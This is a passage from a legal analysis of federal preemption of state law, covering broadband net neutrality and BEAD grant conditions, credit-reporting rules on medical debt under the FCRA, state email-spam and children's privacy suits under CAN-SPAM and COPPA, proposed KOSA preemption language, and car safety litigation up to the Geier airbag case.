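The providers are right that a decision not to regulate can sometimes preempt state law. An agency with power over a subject may study it and conclude that the best rule is no rule, and Title II's forbearance provision gives some such decisions preemptive effect. But in 2018 the FCC concluded that broadband belonged in a category over which it had no such power, and under *Louisiana* an agency needs power to preempt. An FCC that favors deregulation would therefore have to keep authority it considers harmful in order to restrain the states. This follows from how Congress wrote the statute, and Congress could change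 it.

### *Ohio Telecom* and the end of the FCC's choice

In 2024 the FCC, now with a Democratic majority, moved broadband back to Title II and restored net neutrality rules. Providers sued, and on January 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit unanimously struck down the rules in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The panel held that broadband providers offer only an information service, so the FCC had no authority to impose the rules.

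Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC each time it changed its position. The Sixth Circuit no longer had to do so after *Loper Bright*, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. The Sixth Circuit's ruling leaves the FCC without a general role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

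The case strengthened the states' position, although it was not about state law. Under the older decisions, a future FCC could have returned broadband to Title II, written weak national rules or forborne from strong ones, and tried to preempt the states on that basis. It cannot do this if broadband is an information service by statute, so the providers' successful argument against the federal rules also leaves the FCC without the power it would need to protect them from state rules.

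Opponents of state broadband laws can still argue that Congress itself chose to leave broadband unregulated. That argument requires Congress to have intended to keep states from regulating it too, and the Second Circuit found no sign of that intention in the Communications Act.

In September 2026 a cable industry group argued that the FCC can use its new rules on faster deployment to stop states from regulating broadband rates, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. Those rules rest on section 253, which protects telecommunications services, and *Ohio Telecom* held that broadband is not a telecommunications service.

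### What providers did in New York

The Supreme Court declined to hear the New York case in December 2024, and the law took effect on January 15, 2025. That day AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state. It blamed "harmful rate regulations" that made investment uneconomical, according to Community Networks' *In Our View*, which added that the service had reached only about 2 percent of residents. Industry groups cited AT&T's exit in a renewed appeal to the Supreme Court, which again declined to hear the case.

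AT&T resumed the service in early 2026 with the law still in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Fixed Wireless Back in New York* (2026). The larger providers had never left, and New York's utility regulator had found in 2024 that Verizon and Charter already offered low-income plans that met the law's terms or came close. One small provider's temporary departure is weak evidence that price caps drive companies away. It is also hard to judge from New York what a cap costs companies, because the state's biggest providers had to change so little.

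Legislators in Massachusetts, Vermont and California introduced similar bills in 2025. California's legislators dropped theirs that year because of a condition on federal money, although no court had ruled against such a law.

### A grant condition in place of preemption

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes the money to states, which pass it on to providers. Under terms that NTIA (2025) issued in November 2025, a state that takes the money must promise not to enforce net neutrality rules, or any rule that directly or indirectly regulates broadband rates, against a provider that receives a grant.

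The promise covers the provider's whole business in the state. A company that wins a grant to connect a few hundred rural homes escapes these rules for all its city customers too. The condition would last 14 years in California, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026).

NTIA gave two main reasons. It argued that state regulation raises providers' costs and so endangers the projects NTIA is paying for. It also noted that the 2021 statute gives NTIA no authority to regulate broadband rates, and concluded that letting states regulate them would contradict Congress's intent. The second reason reverses the Court's logic in *Louisiana*, which treated the agency's lack of power as a reason to leave the states alone. The first is stronger. A grant condition binds a state because the state agrees to it, so NTIA does not need the power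 to preempt. But it does need authority from Congress to attach the condition, and there is no obvious link between building rural networks and a provider's prices in Los Angeles.

Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, urged California to challenge the condition in court before it signed. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). In November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion, enough to connect 270,000 people, but disputed the condition. It said it could still enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). A letter from the state's utility regulator did not change NTIA's position, according to Broadband Breakfast.

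New York faces the same conflict over its price cap. Verizon and Charter both won grants there, and NTIA wants the state to exempt grant winners from the cap. In May 2026, while New York was still negotiating its contracts, NTIA told providers not to sign any agreement that omitted or altered the required promise. Its memo, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), calls the promise "an enforceable contractual right". If either state tries to enforce its law against a grant winner, the company can invoke its contract with the state, even if federal law does not preempt the state law.

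## Credit reporting: a list of preempted subjects and the state laws around it

In credit reporting, unlike in broadband, Congress itself displaced state law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and repayment and sell reports based on them to lenders, insurers and employers. The FCRA leaves most state law in force but bars states from regulating a list of subjects. Most lawsuits over it are about how broad each listed subject is.

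### A general rule and its exceptions

Section 1681t of the U.S. Code contains both a savings clause and a list of preempted subjects. The savings clause, subsection (a), keeps state laws on "the collection, distribution, or use of any information on consumers" in force unless they are inconsistent with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Until 1996 this was the whole rule, and it gave states broad freedom to legislate. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *What CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong* that the Ninth Circuit held in 1979 that a state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers more than the federal act does.

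In 1996 Congress added subsection (b), which forbids states to impose any "requirement or prohibition" on certain subjects. These include:

- prescreening, in which lenders buy lists of people to whom they will offer credit
- the time a bureau has to respond when a consumer disputes an entry
- the information contained in credit reports
- the duties of furnishers, the businesses that supply information to the bureaus
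- the exchange of information among affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership

On these subjects a state law can fall even if it is perfectly consistent with the FCRA.

The list of preempted subjects has its own exemptions. For some subjects, including the contents of reports, Congress exempted every state law in effect on September 30, 1996. For others it exempted particular statutes: one Massachusetts and one California provision on furnishers, and a Vermont law on sharing among affiliates. Such exemptions are hard to narrow because a court has little to interpret beyond a date or a citation. They also don't cover later laws, so a state that had not legislated by 1996 got nothing from them.

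### The sunset that Congress repealed

The 1996 list was a compromise with a sunset provision, according to *Consumer Data Industry Association v. State of Texas*, a 2026 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. The list would not preempt a state law enacted after January 1, 2004, if that law gave consumers greater protection than the FCRA and stated explicitly that it was meant to supplement the federal act. Representative Joseph Kennedy II, a sponsor, had told the House in 1994 that after eight years states would be able to "enact tougher laws".

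In 2003, a few weeks before the preemptions were due to expire, Congress made them permanent in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act. The Senate Banking Committee had held six hearings on the subject that year. A Federal Reserve official testified that state restrictions on what reports contain could make credit scarcer and more expensive. AARP, which represents older Americans, wanted the preemptions to expire unless Congress passed stronger consumer protections. The national system had by then been running for seven years, and Representative Spencer Bachus argued that letting the preemptions expire would put it in jeopardy. Bernie Sanders, then a member of the House, objected that keeping them would stop states from protecting consumers better.

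Consumers received new federal rights in exchange, including a free credit report every year and a procedure for blocking entries that result from identity theft. The states' own gains were modest. For several of the new identity theft provisions, Congress preempted state law only with respect to "the conduct required by the specific provisions" of the federal act, rather than on the whole subject. A state may therefore impose identity theft duties on a bureau that the federal provisions do not address. Congress also added identity theft laws to the savings clause in subsection (a). States gained no new authority over the contents of credit reports, where they had expected to regain the most.

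### California's SB 1 and the wrong savings clause

California enacted its Financial Information Privacy Act, known as SB 1, in 2003. The act requires financial institutions to give customers notice and a choice about how they share or sell personal information. It lets customers opt out of some sharing between a bank and its affiliates.

California's SB 1 seemed to have a strong exemption protecting it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the main federal law on financial privacy, has a savings clause, codified in section 6807 of the U.S. Code, that preserves state laws unless they are inconsistent with the federal privacy provisions. The clause treats a state law as consistent if it gives consumers "greater protection," as SB 1 did.

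Three banking trade associations sued anyway, relying on the FCRA's list. A federal district court ruled for California in June 2004, in part because of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley clause. The federal banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission then joined the banks in urging the Ninth Circuit to reverse, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Ninth Circuit reversed in June 2005, and Judge Fletcher's opinion in *American Bankers Association v. Gould* held that the FCRA preempted at least part of SB 1's rules on affiliates.

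The savings clause could not help SB 1 because it provides only that "this subchapter", the privacy part of Gramm-Leach-Bliley, shall not supersede state law. The FCRA is a different statute with its own preemption clause, so SB 1 could fully satisfy the "greater protection" test and still regulate a subject that the FCRA had preempted. Vermont's law on affiliate sharing avoided this problem because Congress had exempted it by name in the FCRA itself.

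The banks won only in part. They read the FCRA's reference to the exchange of "information" among affiliates to cover any information, but the Ninth Circuit limited it to information that meets the FCRA's definition of a consumer report. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Partially Reinstates California Financial Privacy Law's Affiliate Sharing Opt Out* summarizes that definition as information used for credit, employment or insurance purposes. The court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether any of the affiliate rules could survive under that reading.

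The district court threw out the affiliate rules entirely. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit reversed again, 2–1, in *American Bankers Association v. Lockyer*, an opinion by Judge Graber. The majority severed the preempted application of the rules and kept the rest, Courthouse News reported. Customers kept their right to opt out when the information is not consumer report information, according to Proskauer's *California's Financial Information Privacy Act Affiliate Sharing Provisions Narrowly Survive Complete Preemption* (2008). The lawsuit did not concern SB 1's separate limits on sharing with outside companies.

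California cannot let customers stop a bank from sending their records of late payments to an affiliate that will use them to decide whether to give a loan. The state's opt-out should apply, however, if the bank tells an affiliated broker about a customer's large deposits so that the broker can pitch investments. This distinction is legally workable but awkward for consumers, because it depends on how the affiliate will use the information, which the bank knows much better than the customer does.

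An exemption in one federal statute therefore does not protect state laws from preemption by another unless Congress writes it to do so, for example by providing that no federal law preempts the state laws it describes.

### Medical debt and *Frey*

Since 2019 the main dispute has been over medical debt. States that restrict its reporting argue that people rarely choose to incur it and that the bills are often wrong. The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, have voluntarily dropped medical debts that are under $500, paid or less than a year overdue. About 15 million people still have medical debt on their credit reports, according to an NCLC survey of state laws (2025, last updated September 2026).

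Maine passed two laws in 2019. One barred bureaus from reporting a medical debt until 180 days after the consumer first fell behind, and required them to remove it once the consumer had paid or settled it. The other required bureaus to remove any debt they found to result from economic abuse, such as when a partner used coercion to charge purchases to someone's credit card. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the bureaus, sued, and a district court held that the FCRA preempted both laws.

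The First Circuit reversed in February 2022 in *Consumer Data Industry Assoc. v. Frey*, an opinion by Judge Delgado-Hernández. The dispute was about one item on the list, which preempts state law on "any subject matter regulated under" section 1681c of the FCRA, "relating to information contained in consumer reports". CDIA argued that the last phrase defines the subject, so states may not regulate the contents of credit reports at all. The court replied that this reading makes the words "regulated under" and the reference to section 1681c superfluous, since Congress could have preempted state law on every subject "relating to information contained in consumer reports". The court also cited the Supreme Court's decision about the towed car, which had treated the phrase "with respect to" as a limit on preemption.

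The court then looked at section 1681c, which forbids bureaus to report bankruptcies more than ten years old and most other adverse information more than seven years old. Medical debt is adverse information, but the court thought the federal rule was about how old the information is. Maine's 180-day wait applies to new debts, which section 1681c does not address.

CDIA also argued that Congress's 2018 restriction on reporting some veterans' medical debt counted as a rule on the subject of medical debt. The First Circuit answered that Congress could have written a rule for everyone. Bills to do so in 2013 and 2018 had died in committee.

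In *Frey*, the First Circuit sent the case back to determine whether the FCRA preempted parts of the two Maine laws, including the medical debt law as it applied to veterans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to CDIA. In January 2024 the district court found both laws only partially preempted, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Maine district court rules FCRA partially preempts state law* (2024).

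### The regulator changes its mind

In July 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer credit, adopted much the same view as *Frey* in an interpretive rule, which is a form of guidance despite its name. The CFPB said states could regulate credit reporting more strictly wherever the FCRA did not expressly stop them, according to Reed Smith's *CFPB's interpretive rule opens the door for states* (2022). On the CFPB's reading, section 1681c regulates how long an item may stay on a report, but generally not which items may appear in the first place, or when.

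Colorado and New York restricted the reporting of medical debt in 2023. By September 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to the National Consumer Law Center.

Under President Trump, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 rule in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not criticize the rule's interpretation, according to NCLC's *What States Can Do* (2025). The CFPB did criticize it that October in a new interpretive rule, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which declared that the FCRA generally preempts state laws that "touch on broad areas of credit reporting". The new rule adopted the reading that CDIA had argued unsuccessfully in *Frey*, that the "relating to" phrases define the subjects closed to state law. The CFPB argued that credit reports become less useful if lenders can't compare consumers across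 the country, and concluded that states may not keep medical debt off credit reports. KFF Health News quoted the CFPB's claim that Congress meant to "occupy the field of consumer reporting".

That claim is hard to reconcile with subsection (a), which saves state laws on consumer information in general terms. Congress also would not have needed to list preempted subjects if it had occupied the field.

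The CFPB also admitted that its new rule binds nobody, writing that parties who care about a particular state law "can litigate such questions in court" (quoted in Perr 2025, *CFPB's New Interpretive Rule Clarifies Federal Preemption of State Credit Reporting Laws*). Before *Loper Bright*, litigants would have argued over how much deference each rule deserved.

### What courts have done since

By then, a federal judge in Texas had sided with the industry in a case about a federal rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the CFPB had banned medical debt from the credit reports that lenders use. Under new leadership, the CFPB joined the industry in asking the court to strike down the ban, and the court did so in July. The FCRA lets bureaus report medical information if they code it to protect the patient's privacy, and the judge concluded that the CFPB could not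 forbid what the statute permits. He added that a state could not forbid it either, according to American Banker's *Texas judges repeals CFPB's medical debt rule*.

The remark about states was not part of the holding, since no state law was before the court. The comparison is also weak, because a state, unlike an agency, does not need Congress to grant it power. A federal statute that merely allows bureaus to report something therefore does not by itself prevent a state from forbidding it.

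On August 10, 2026, in CDIA's suit against Texas, Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas issued the first ruling on a state law after the CFPB's reversal. The 2019 Texas law barred credit bureaus from reporting certain surprise medical bills, the balances that insured patients owe to emergency and other providers outside their insurer's network. Citing *Loper Bright*, Pitman deferred to neither of the CFPB's rules. He agreed with *Frey* that the FCRA does not preempt every state law on the contents of credit reports. But he held that it does preempt the Texas law, and he permanently barred the state from enforcing it.

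Pitman reached this result by reading section 1681c differently from *Frey*. *Frey* took the regulated subject to be old adverse information, but Pitman thought it could just as reasonably be adverse information of any age. He found the text ambiguous, so he turned to the history of the sunset, which *Frey* had not discussed. Congress had first planned to let states pass more protective laws from 2004, then decided in 2003 that national uniformity was better. He considered this strong evidence that Congress meant to keep states from restricting any adverse information, including medical debt.

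He drew more from the history than it supports. The repeal shows that Congress wanted to preempt the listed subjects permanently, but those subjects could still be narrow. AARP's 2003 testimony is better evidence for his view, because AARP opposed preemption and still described the preempted subject as the information that reports may include, with the age of that information as only one part.

Pitman also reasoned that the 1996 list must have added something to the older rule against inconsistent state laws. He wrote that the older rule already protected the seven-year limit from a shorter state limit, such as five years, so the list had to do more than that. But under the Ninth Circuit's 1979 decision, a five-year limit would not have been inconsistent, because it protects consumers more. The list would then have changed the law even on *Frey*'s narrow reading, by stopping states from shortening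 the seven years.

The decision is less persuasive as a guide to future cases for two other reasons. Texas never answered the argument about adverse information, and the word "adverse" does not appear in its brief. Pitman quoted the presumption against preemption, but found two reasonable readings and chose the one that favors preemption. This may not have been an error, because the Fifth Circuit, whose precedents bind him, no longer applies the presumption to express preemption clauses. But a court in the First or Third Circuit could well decide the same question for the state.

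Pitman also accepted the argument about veterans that *Frey* had rejected. He wrote that by restricting the reporting of only some veterans' medical debts, Congress had allowed bureaus to report everyone else's. His decision conflicts with the First Circuit's on both points, although a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

Two more cases will test the competing readings, one of them in Maine. In 2025 the state replaced its 180-day wait for reporting medical debt with a complete ban, and the preemption question is back before the district court there, according to NCLC. *Frey* binds that court, but it concerned a delay, so CDIA can argue that a permanent ban intrudes further on the federal scheme. The CFPB's 2022 rule would have protected both delays and bans, because it treated what may appear on a report as outside section 1681c.

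In Colorado, the debt collectors' trade association ACA International sued on November 5, 2025, eight days after the CFPB's new rule took effect. A member company, the Fresno Credit Bureau, joined the suit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ACA files suit challenging Colorado law that omits medical debts* (2025). ACA International's *Complaint* (2025) argues that the FCRA expressly preempts Colorado's ban and that the ban frustrates the federal goal of uniform national standards. It also claims that the ban violates the First Amendment by suppressing accurate information, a claim that could defeat the law even if the preemption arguments fail. In July 2026, Colorado moved to dismiss part of the suit (Colorado Attorney General, *Motion to Dismiss in Part the Second Amended Complaint*, 2026).

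### Drafting around the list

Because the list is closed, states can try to reach the same result by regulating something that is not on it. NCLC's *What States Can Do to Prevent Medical Debt from Ruining Credit Reports* recommends two provisions. One forbids lenders, employers and landlords to consider medical debt. The other requires hospitals and doctors to bar their debt collectors, by contract, from reporting patients' debts. California and Maryland have adopted versions of both. If a court struck down their limits on what bureaus may report, a California hospital would still have to keep its collectors from sending the debts to the bureaus.

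The contract provision is the cleverer of the two and perhaps the more vulnerable to preemption. Furnishers' duties are also on the list, and a court that reads the list broadly might treat a mandatory contract term as equivalent to a ban on furnishing. The Second and Ninth Circuits have read the furnisher item narrowly, which helps states such as New York and California. The District of Columbia acted more directly on August 20, 2026, ten days after the Texas ruling, with a law that prohibits furnishing medical debt to the bureaus.

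## Email and children's data: exceptions for deception and for consistent state laws

For credit reporting, Congress left most state law in force and listed the subjects that states could not regulate. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 does the reverse for commercial email, preempting nearly all state regulation with a short exception for laws against "falsity or deception". Courts soon narrowed that exception, although state claims have done better under it since 2025. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 preempts only state liability that is "inconsistent" with it, and courts have mostly interpreted that clause in the states' favor.

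### What the CAN-SPAM Act leaves to the states

The CAN-SPAM Act allows unsolicited commercial email but requires senders to include a postal address and let people opt out. It also forbids deceptive subject lines and materially false headers (the "from" line and routing data). Many states already had differing spam laws in 2003, and a sender can't tell from an email address which state's law applies. Congress therefore preempted any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except to the extent that it prohibits "falsity or deception in any portion" of a message. A second provision spares both laws that are not specific to email, such as tort and contract law, and laws on fraud or computer crime.

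The exception matters most to email recipients. Only government agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers harmed by a violation can sue under the federal act, so ordinary recipients can sue only under state law. Some state laws set damages at a fixed sum for each email or each day of violations, so a trivial error can be very expensive.

### *Omega* and the eleven cruise advertisements

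The Fourth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to interpret the exception, in *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), an opinion by Judge Wilkinson. Mark Mumma ran a small web company in Oklahoma and an anti-spam website called sueaspammer.com. His company received eleven emails from Cruise.com, a subsidiary of the travel agency Omega. The emails said that the recipient had signed up for the mailing list, which Mumma denied. They also had a "from" address that Cruise.com had apparently stopped using and a header that mentioned a domain unconnected to Cruise.com.

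Recipients could still tell who sent the emails. Each one had a link to Cruise.com's website, a toll-free number and a way to opt out. Mumma told Omega's lawyer that he would not use the opt-out link because "only idiots do that". He threatened to sue for at least $150,000 under federal and state law unless Omega paid him $6,250. Oklahoma's statute authorized damages of $25,000 for each day of violations.

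The court held that the CAN-SPAM Act preempted the Oklahoma claims. "Falsity" can mean either untruth or deceit, and because the word appears beside "deception", the court took it to refer to "traditionally tortious or wrongful conduct". The court also noted that the federal act punishes false headers only if they are materially false. If Oklahoma could impose liability for any error, careful senders everywhere would have to follow Oklahoma's rule, since they don't know where their recipients live. The exception would then "virtually swallow" the preemption clause.

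The argument from the neighboring word is weaker because the statute covers falsity *or* deception, and "falsity" adds little if it also requires something like deceit. The argument about materiality is better, since it would be odd for Congress to reject liability for small errors and then let a single state impose it nationally. Goldman, in *Fourth Circuit Rejects Anti-Spam Lawsuit*, concluded that after *Omega* the exception covered only fraud and other tortious misrepresentation, and that at a minimum states could no longer punish immaterial falsehoods.

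### *Gordon* and the professional plaintiff

Three years later the Ninth Circuit adopted the same interpretation in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), an opinion by Judge Tallman. James Gordon had signed up for 100 to 150 mailing lists, using his own address and addresses he had created for friends and family. He kept the resulting spam and sued the senders. Settlements were his only income. He accused Virtumundo, an online marketer, of sending about 13,800 unlawful emails, and at one point sought more than $10 million.

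Gordon relied on Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act of 1998 (CEMA), part of which forbids emails that misrepresent or obscure their origin. Virtumundo's advertisements came from addresses such as "CriminalJustice@vm-mail.com", which did not name the company. But Virtumundo had properly registered those domains, anyone could look up the owner in a public database, and Gordon admitted that the addresses had not misled him.

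The court held that the plaintiff's complaint was "at best" about incomplete information. A state rule requiring the sender's name in the "from" line would be a labeling requirement. According to the Senate committee's report on the CAN-SPAM Act, the act would preempt state labeling requirements but not state laws against fraudulent or deceptive headers, *subject lines* or content.

Washington's attorney general had suggested that the court avoid the preemption question by interpreting CEMA to reach only deception. The court declined because a state appeals court had already given "misrepresent" and "obscure" their broad dictionary meanings. It added that Washington's legislature or courts could narrow the statute. Gordon had also complained about subject lines, but he never identified one, so the court did not decide whether the CAN-SPAM Act preempts that part of CEMA.

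Both courts mentioned tort and fraud, but neither held that a plaintiff must prove every element of fraud, which usually include reliance on the false statement and a resulting loss. A California trial court changed its mind and let state-law claims against Reunion.com proceed, and the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal, according to Venkat (2010), in *Reunion.com Back to District Court*. In 2014, another federal judge in California held that a plaintiff need not plead reliance or damages to avoid preemption, according to *Wagner v. Digital Publishing Corporation et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

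### *Brown v. Old Navy* and the return of the subject line

CEMA also forbids "false or misleading information in the subject line". Shoppers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy under this provision over four kinds of email, according to the Washington Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025). Some announced offers that lasted longer than the subject line stated. Others falsely indicated that an old offer was new, that an offer was about to end, or that Old Navy had extended a promotion. Old Navy argued that the law covers only subject lines that disguise an email's commercial nature. K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits for False or Misleading Email* (2025) reports that the court ruled 5–4 in April 2025 that the provision covers *any* false or misleading information in the subject line.

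In *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) count 105 suits that plaintiffs filed under CEMA within a year. They defend retailers in more than a dozen of these cases. They calculate that at $500 per email, one message to 5,000 Washington residents could cost a company $2.5 million. They know of no plaintiff who claims to have read the emails.

The retailers argued preemption, relying on *Gordon*, but federal judges in Washington rejected the defense in several rulings between December 2025 and May 2026. In a suit against Nike, Judge Robart noted that the exception for "falsity or deception" does not mention fraud or tort law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act Against CAN-SPAM Preemption*. He also distinguished *Gordon* as a case about headers. A May 2026 ruling against Skechers likewise held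 that the subject-line provision falls within the federal exception (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *No Easy Walkaway*, 2026).

The fullest explanation is in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* from a February 2026 case against the cosmetics chain Ulta in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington. One Ulta subject line read "Your $10 off expires Saturday!", and the plaintiffs claimed that Ulta extended or repeated such offers. Judge Pennell observed that *Brown* had broadened CEMA but had also excluded "mere puffery" and technical errors. *Brown* limited the provision to facts people rely on when deciding what to buy, such as price or how long a sale lasts. She concluded that Washington's highest court had done what the *Gordon* court invited the state to do.

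This is a better reason than the difference between headers and subject lines. The federal exception covers "any portion" of a message, so it applies equally to headers and subject lines, and *Gordon*'s reading of it still binds judges in Washington. But a false deadline for a discount is much more serious than an outdated return address. The CAN-SPAM Act forbids subject lines that a sender knows, or should know, are likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact. Washington's rule is close to that standard, though it lets recipients sue.

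Retailers still argue that a subject line nobody read could hardly have been material to anyone. In May 2026 a retail trade group urged the court in the Ulta case to allow an early appeal, contending that states may enforce only narrow, fraud-based limits (RILA's *Shahpur v. Ulta Salon, Cosmetics & Fragrance, Inc*, 2026). Another judge paused suits against Home Depot and Bed Bath & Beyond to await a related Ninth Circuit appeal, according to Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling*.

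Washington's legislature has meanwhile lowered CEMA's penalty to $100 per email, effective June 11, 2026, so the 5,000 emails in the lawyers' example would now bring $500,000 in penalties. The amended law also requires more explicitly that the sender knew of the falsehood. This brings it closer to the federal act and should make it harder to argue that the state is punishing innocent mistakes.

### COPPA and *Jones v. Google*

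COPPA requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and other services that know they are dealing with a child, to notify parents and get their consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the act, and parents cannot sue under it. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under the act.

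In *Jones v. Google*, children sued through their guardians for damages under several states' privacy and consumer protection laws. They alleged that YouTube had used persistent identifiers, codes that identify a device over time, to track them for targeted advertising without parental consent. Google had already agreed in 2019 to pay $170 million to settle similar allegations by the FTC and New York. A federal district court in California dismissed the children's case as preempted.

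Google's argument was about remedies. Congress had chosen who could enforce COPPA and had left out private plaintiffs. If "treatment" includes enforcement, a state law that allows private suits treats the same conduct differently than COPPA does, even if it imposes an identical duty.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in December 2022 and reinstated the claims. It held that a state law is inconsistent if it contradicts federal law or obstructs federal objectives, and that a state law with the same requirements as federal law does neither. A ban on inconsistent state laws implies that consistent ones survive, and the court thought it made no sense for Congress to preserve those laws but forbid every state remedy for breaking them. In 1979, the same court had given "inconsistent" in the original Fair Credit Reporting Act an interpretation similarly favorable to state law.

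Google asked for a rehearing, and the court invited the FTC's views. The FTC agreed with the panel in May 2023, saying that Congress had not meant to bar states from protecting children's privacy online and that COPPA did not preempt state claims consistent with it. The court denied the rehearing and in July 2023 issued an amended opinion that cited the FTC's support. Google agreed in 2025 to settle the case for $30 million.

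*Jones* concerned conduct that would also violate COPPA. It is harder to say whether COPPA preempts a state law that requires more than it does, such as parental consent for 15-year-olds, although the court's definition could allow state laws that supplement the federal one. The *Durnell* decision on pesticide labels does not obviously undermine *Jones*, because COPPA does not forbid state requirements "in addition to" the federal ones.

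### Why the two phrases fared differently

Much of the difference comes from the statutes' wording. The CAN-SPAM Act preempts a state law about commercial email unless the law fits the exception, while COPPA leaves a state law in place unless the company shows that it is inconsistent. A court that is unsure what "falsity" means can therefore protect the federal scheme by reading the exception narrowly, but a court that is unsure what "inconsistent" means has less reason to displace the state law. Wording did not settle everything, because the courts in *Omega* and *Gordon* recited the presumption against preemption, found "falsity" ambiguous, and still ruled against the state law.

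The facts help explain why. Mumma and Gordon both made a practice of pursuing spammers, and they complained about details that had fooled nobody. The *Jones* plaintiffs were young children whom a company had allegedly tracked in secret. The plaintiffs in the recent Washington cases also seek large fixed penalties over emails they may never have opened, but their cases involve a different kind of falsehood, and they have kept defeating the preemption defense. This suggests that Mumma and Gordon did not lose simply because judges disliked them, although Judge Gould's concurrence in *Gordon* did complain of a "litigation factory".

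The FTC's position probably mattered least. The agency did not take part in *Omega* or *Gordon*, and in *Jones* the panel had already ruled for the children before the FTC filed its brief, though its support may have made a rehearing less likely. Washington's attorney general was on the losing side of the preemption question in *Gordon* and has since intervened in several of the new cases to defend CEMA, according to Kelley Drye's *Update on the Wave of CEMA Lawsuits* (2026).

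### "Conflicts with" or "relates to"

Congress has been considering new preemption clauses for children's online safety. The most prominent bill is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate version of May 2025 would preempt a state law only to the extent that it "conflicts with" the act, and would let states provide "greater protection to minors". The House version of December 2025 would forbid states to "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" any law that "relates to" the act's provisions.

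Suppose the federal act required platforms to offer parents a tool for limiting screen time, and a state required platforms to turn off endless scrolling on every child's account. A platform could easily comply with both, so the state law would survive under the Senate's wording. It would probably fall under the House's wording, "relates to", because both rules are about limiting how long children stay online. The Supreme Court read nearly the same phrase broadly in the airline statute. States would also lose the argument that won *Jones*, because a state law that duplicates a federal duty plainly relates to it.

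A state law that makes every user prove their age might keep children away from harmful material but also require them to hand over more personal data. Under the Senate's wording, a court would have to decide whether that counts as "greater protection".

According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, the White House was negotiating with senators in June 2026 to pass KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act (a bill on unauthorized digital replicas of people) in return for a three-year block on state AI laws. Such a package would contain more than one preemption clause, so a state law on children's use of chatbots could satisfy a "greater protection" clause in KOSA and still be preempted by the block on AI laws, unless the block exempted child safety laws. California's SB 1 similarly met the test in one financial privacy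 statute but was preempted under another.

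## Car safety standards and the right to sue

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 stops states from setting a car safety standard that differs from an existing federal one. But it preserves state common law, which judges develop case by case and which includes most tort law, so injured people can still sue carmakers. The Supreme Court narrowed that right in 2000 by barring a suit over a missing airbag, but in 2011 it allowed a similar suit over a missing shoulder belt.

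### The two clauses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the federal standards, which cover brakes, seat belts, roofs and much else. Under the preemption clause, in the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, a state may keep a standard on "the same aspect of performance" as a federal one only if the two are identical, so state regulators can set neither stricter nor weaker standards. States may regulate any aspect of performance that NHTSA has not, and may require better performance from vehicles they buy for their own use.

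The savings clause provides that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

The two clauses are in tension because a verdict can have much the same effect as a regulation. Suppose the federal standard requires a car's roof to bear 6,000 pounds. A state that enacts an 8,000-pound rule violates the preemption clause. But if a jury finds a company negligent because its roof could not bear 8,000 pounds, every carmaker has a reason to build stronger roofs. Courts have to decide whether to treat that verdict as a state standard, which federal law forbids, or as liability that it preserves.

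### The missing airbag in *Geier*

Alexis Geier was injured in a 1992 crash while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda for negligent design under District of Columbia tort law.

Honda had complied with Standard 208, the federal rule on restraints. The 1984 version of the rule phased in passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, such as airbags and automatic seat belts. Carmakers had to install them in 10 percent of their 1987 models, 25 percent of their 1988 models, 40 percent of their 1989 models and all cars from 1990. They could choose the device, though a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars toward the quota.

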